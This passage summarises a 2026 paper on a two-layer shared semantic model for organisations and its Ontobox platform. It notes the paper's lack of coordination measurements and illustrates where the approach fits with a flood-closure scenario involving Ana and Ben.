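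Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, propose a shared model for organisations. One layer records the current facts and the actions that agents can take, and a second layer contains probabilistic causal relations that software learns from the first. People and AI systems would work from parts of this model and could change it only through approved actions. Their platform, Ontobox, runs systems for a private clinic, car loans and hydroponic farms. This shows that people can build such systems, but Mantsivoda and Gavrilina report no measurements of whether agents coordinate better when they share a model.

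They recommend the approach only where concepts are explicit and stable, rules govern what agents do, and everyone can inspect the current state. They say it partly suits traffic systems and poorly suits robots in unfamiliar places. Ana and Ben could keep the closure log, the repair schedule and the rules for the siren in such a model. It would be harder to include how wet the soil is upstream, because neither of them can look that up.
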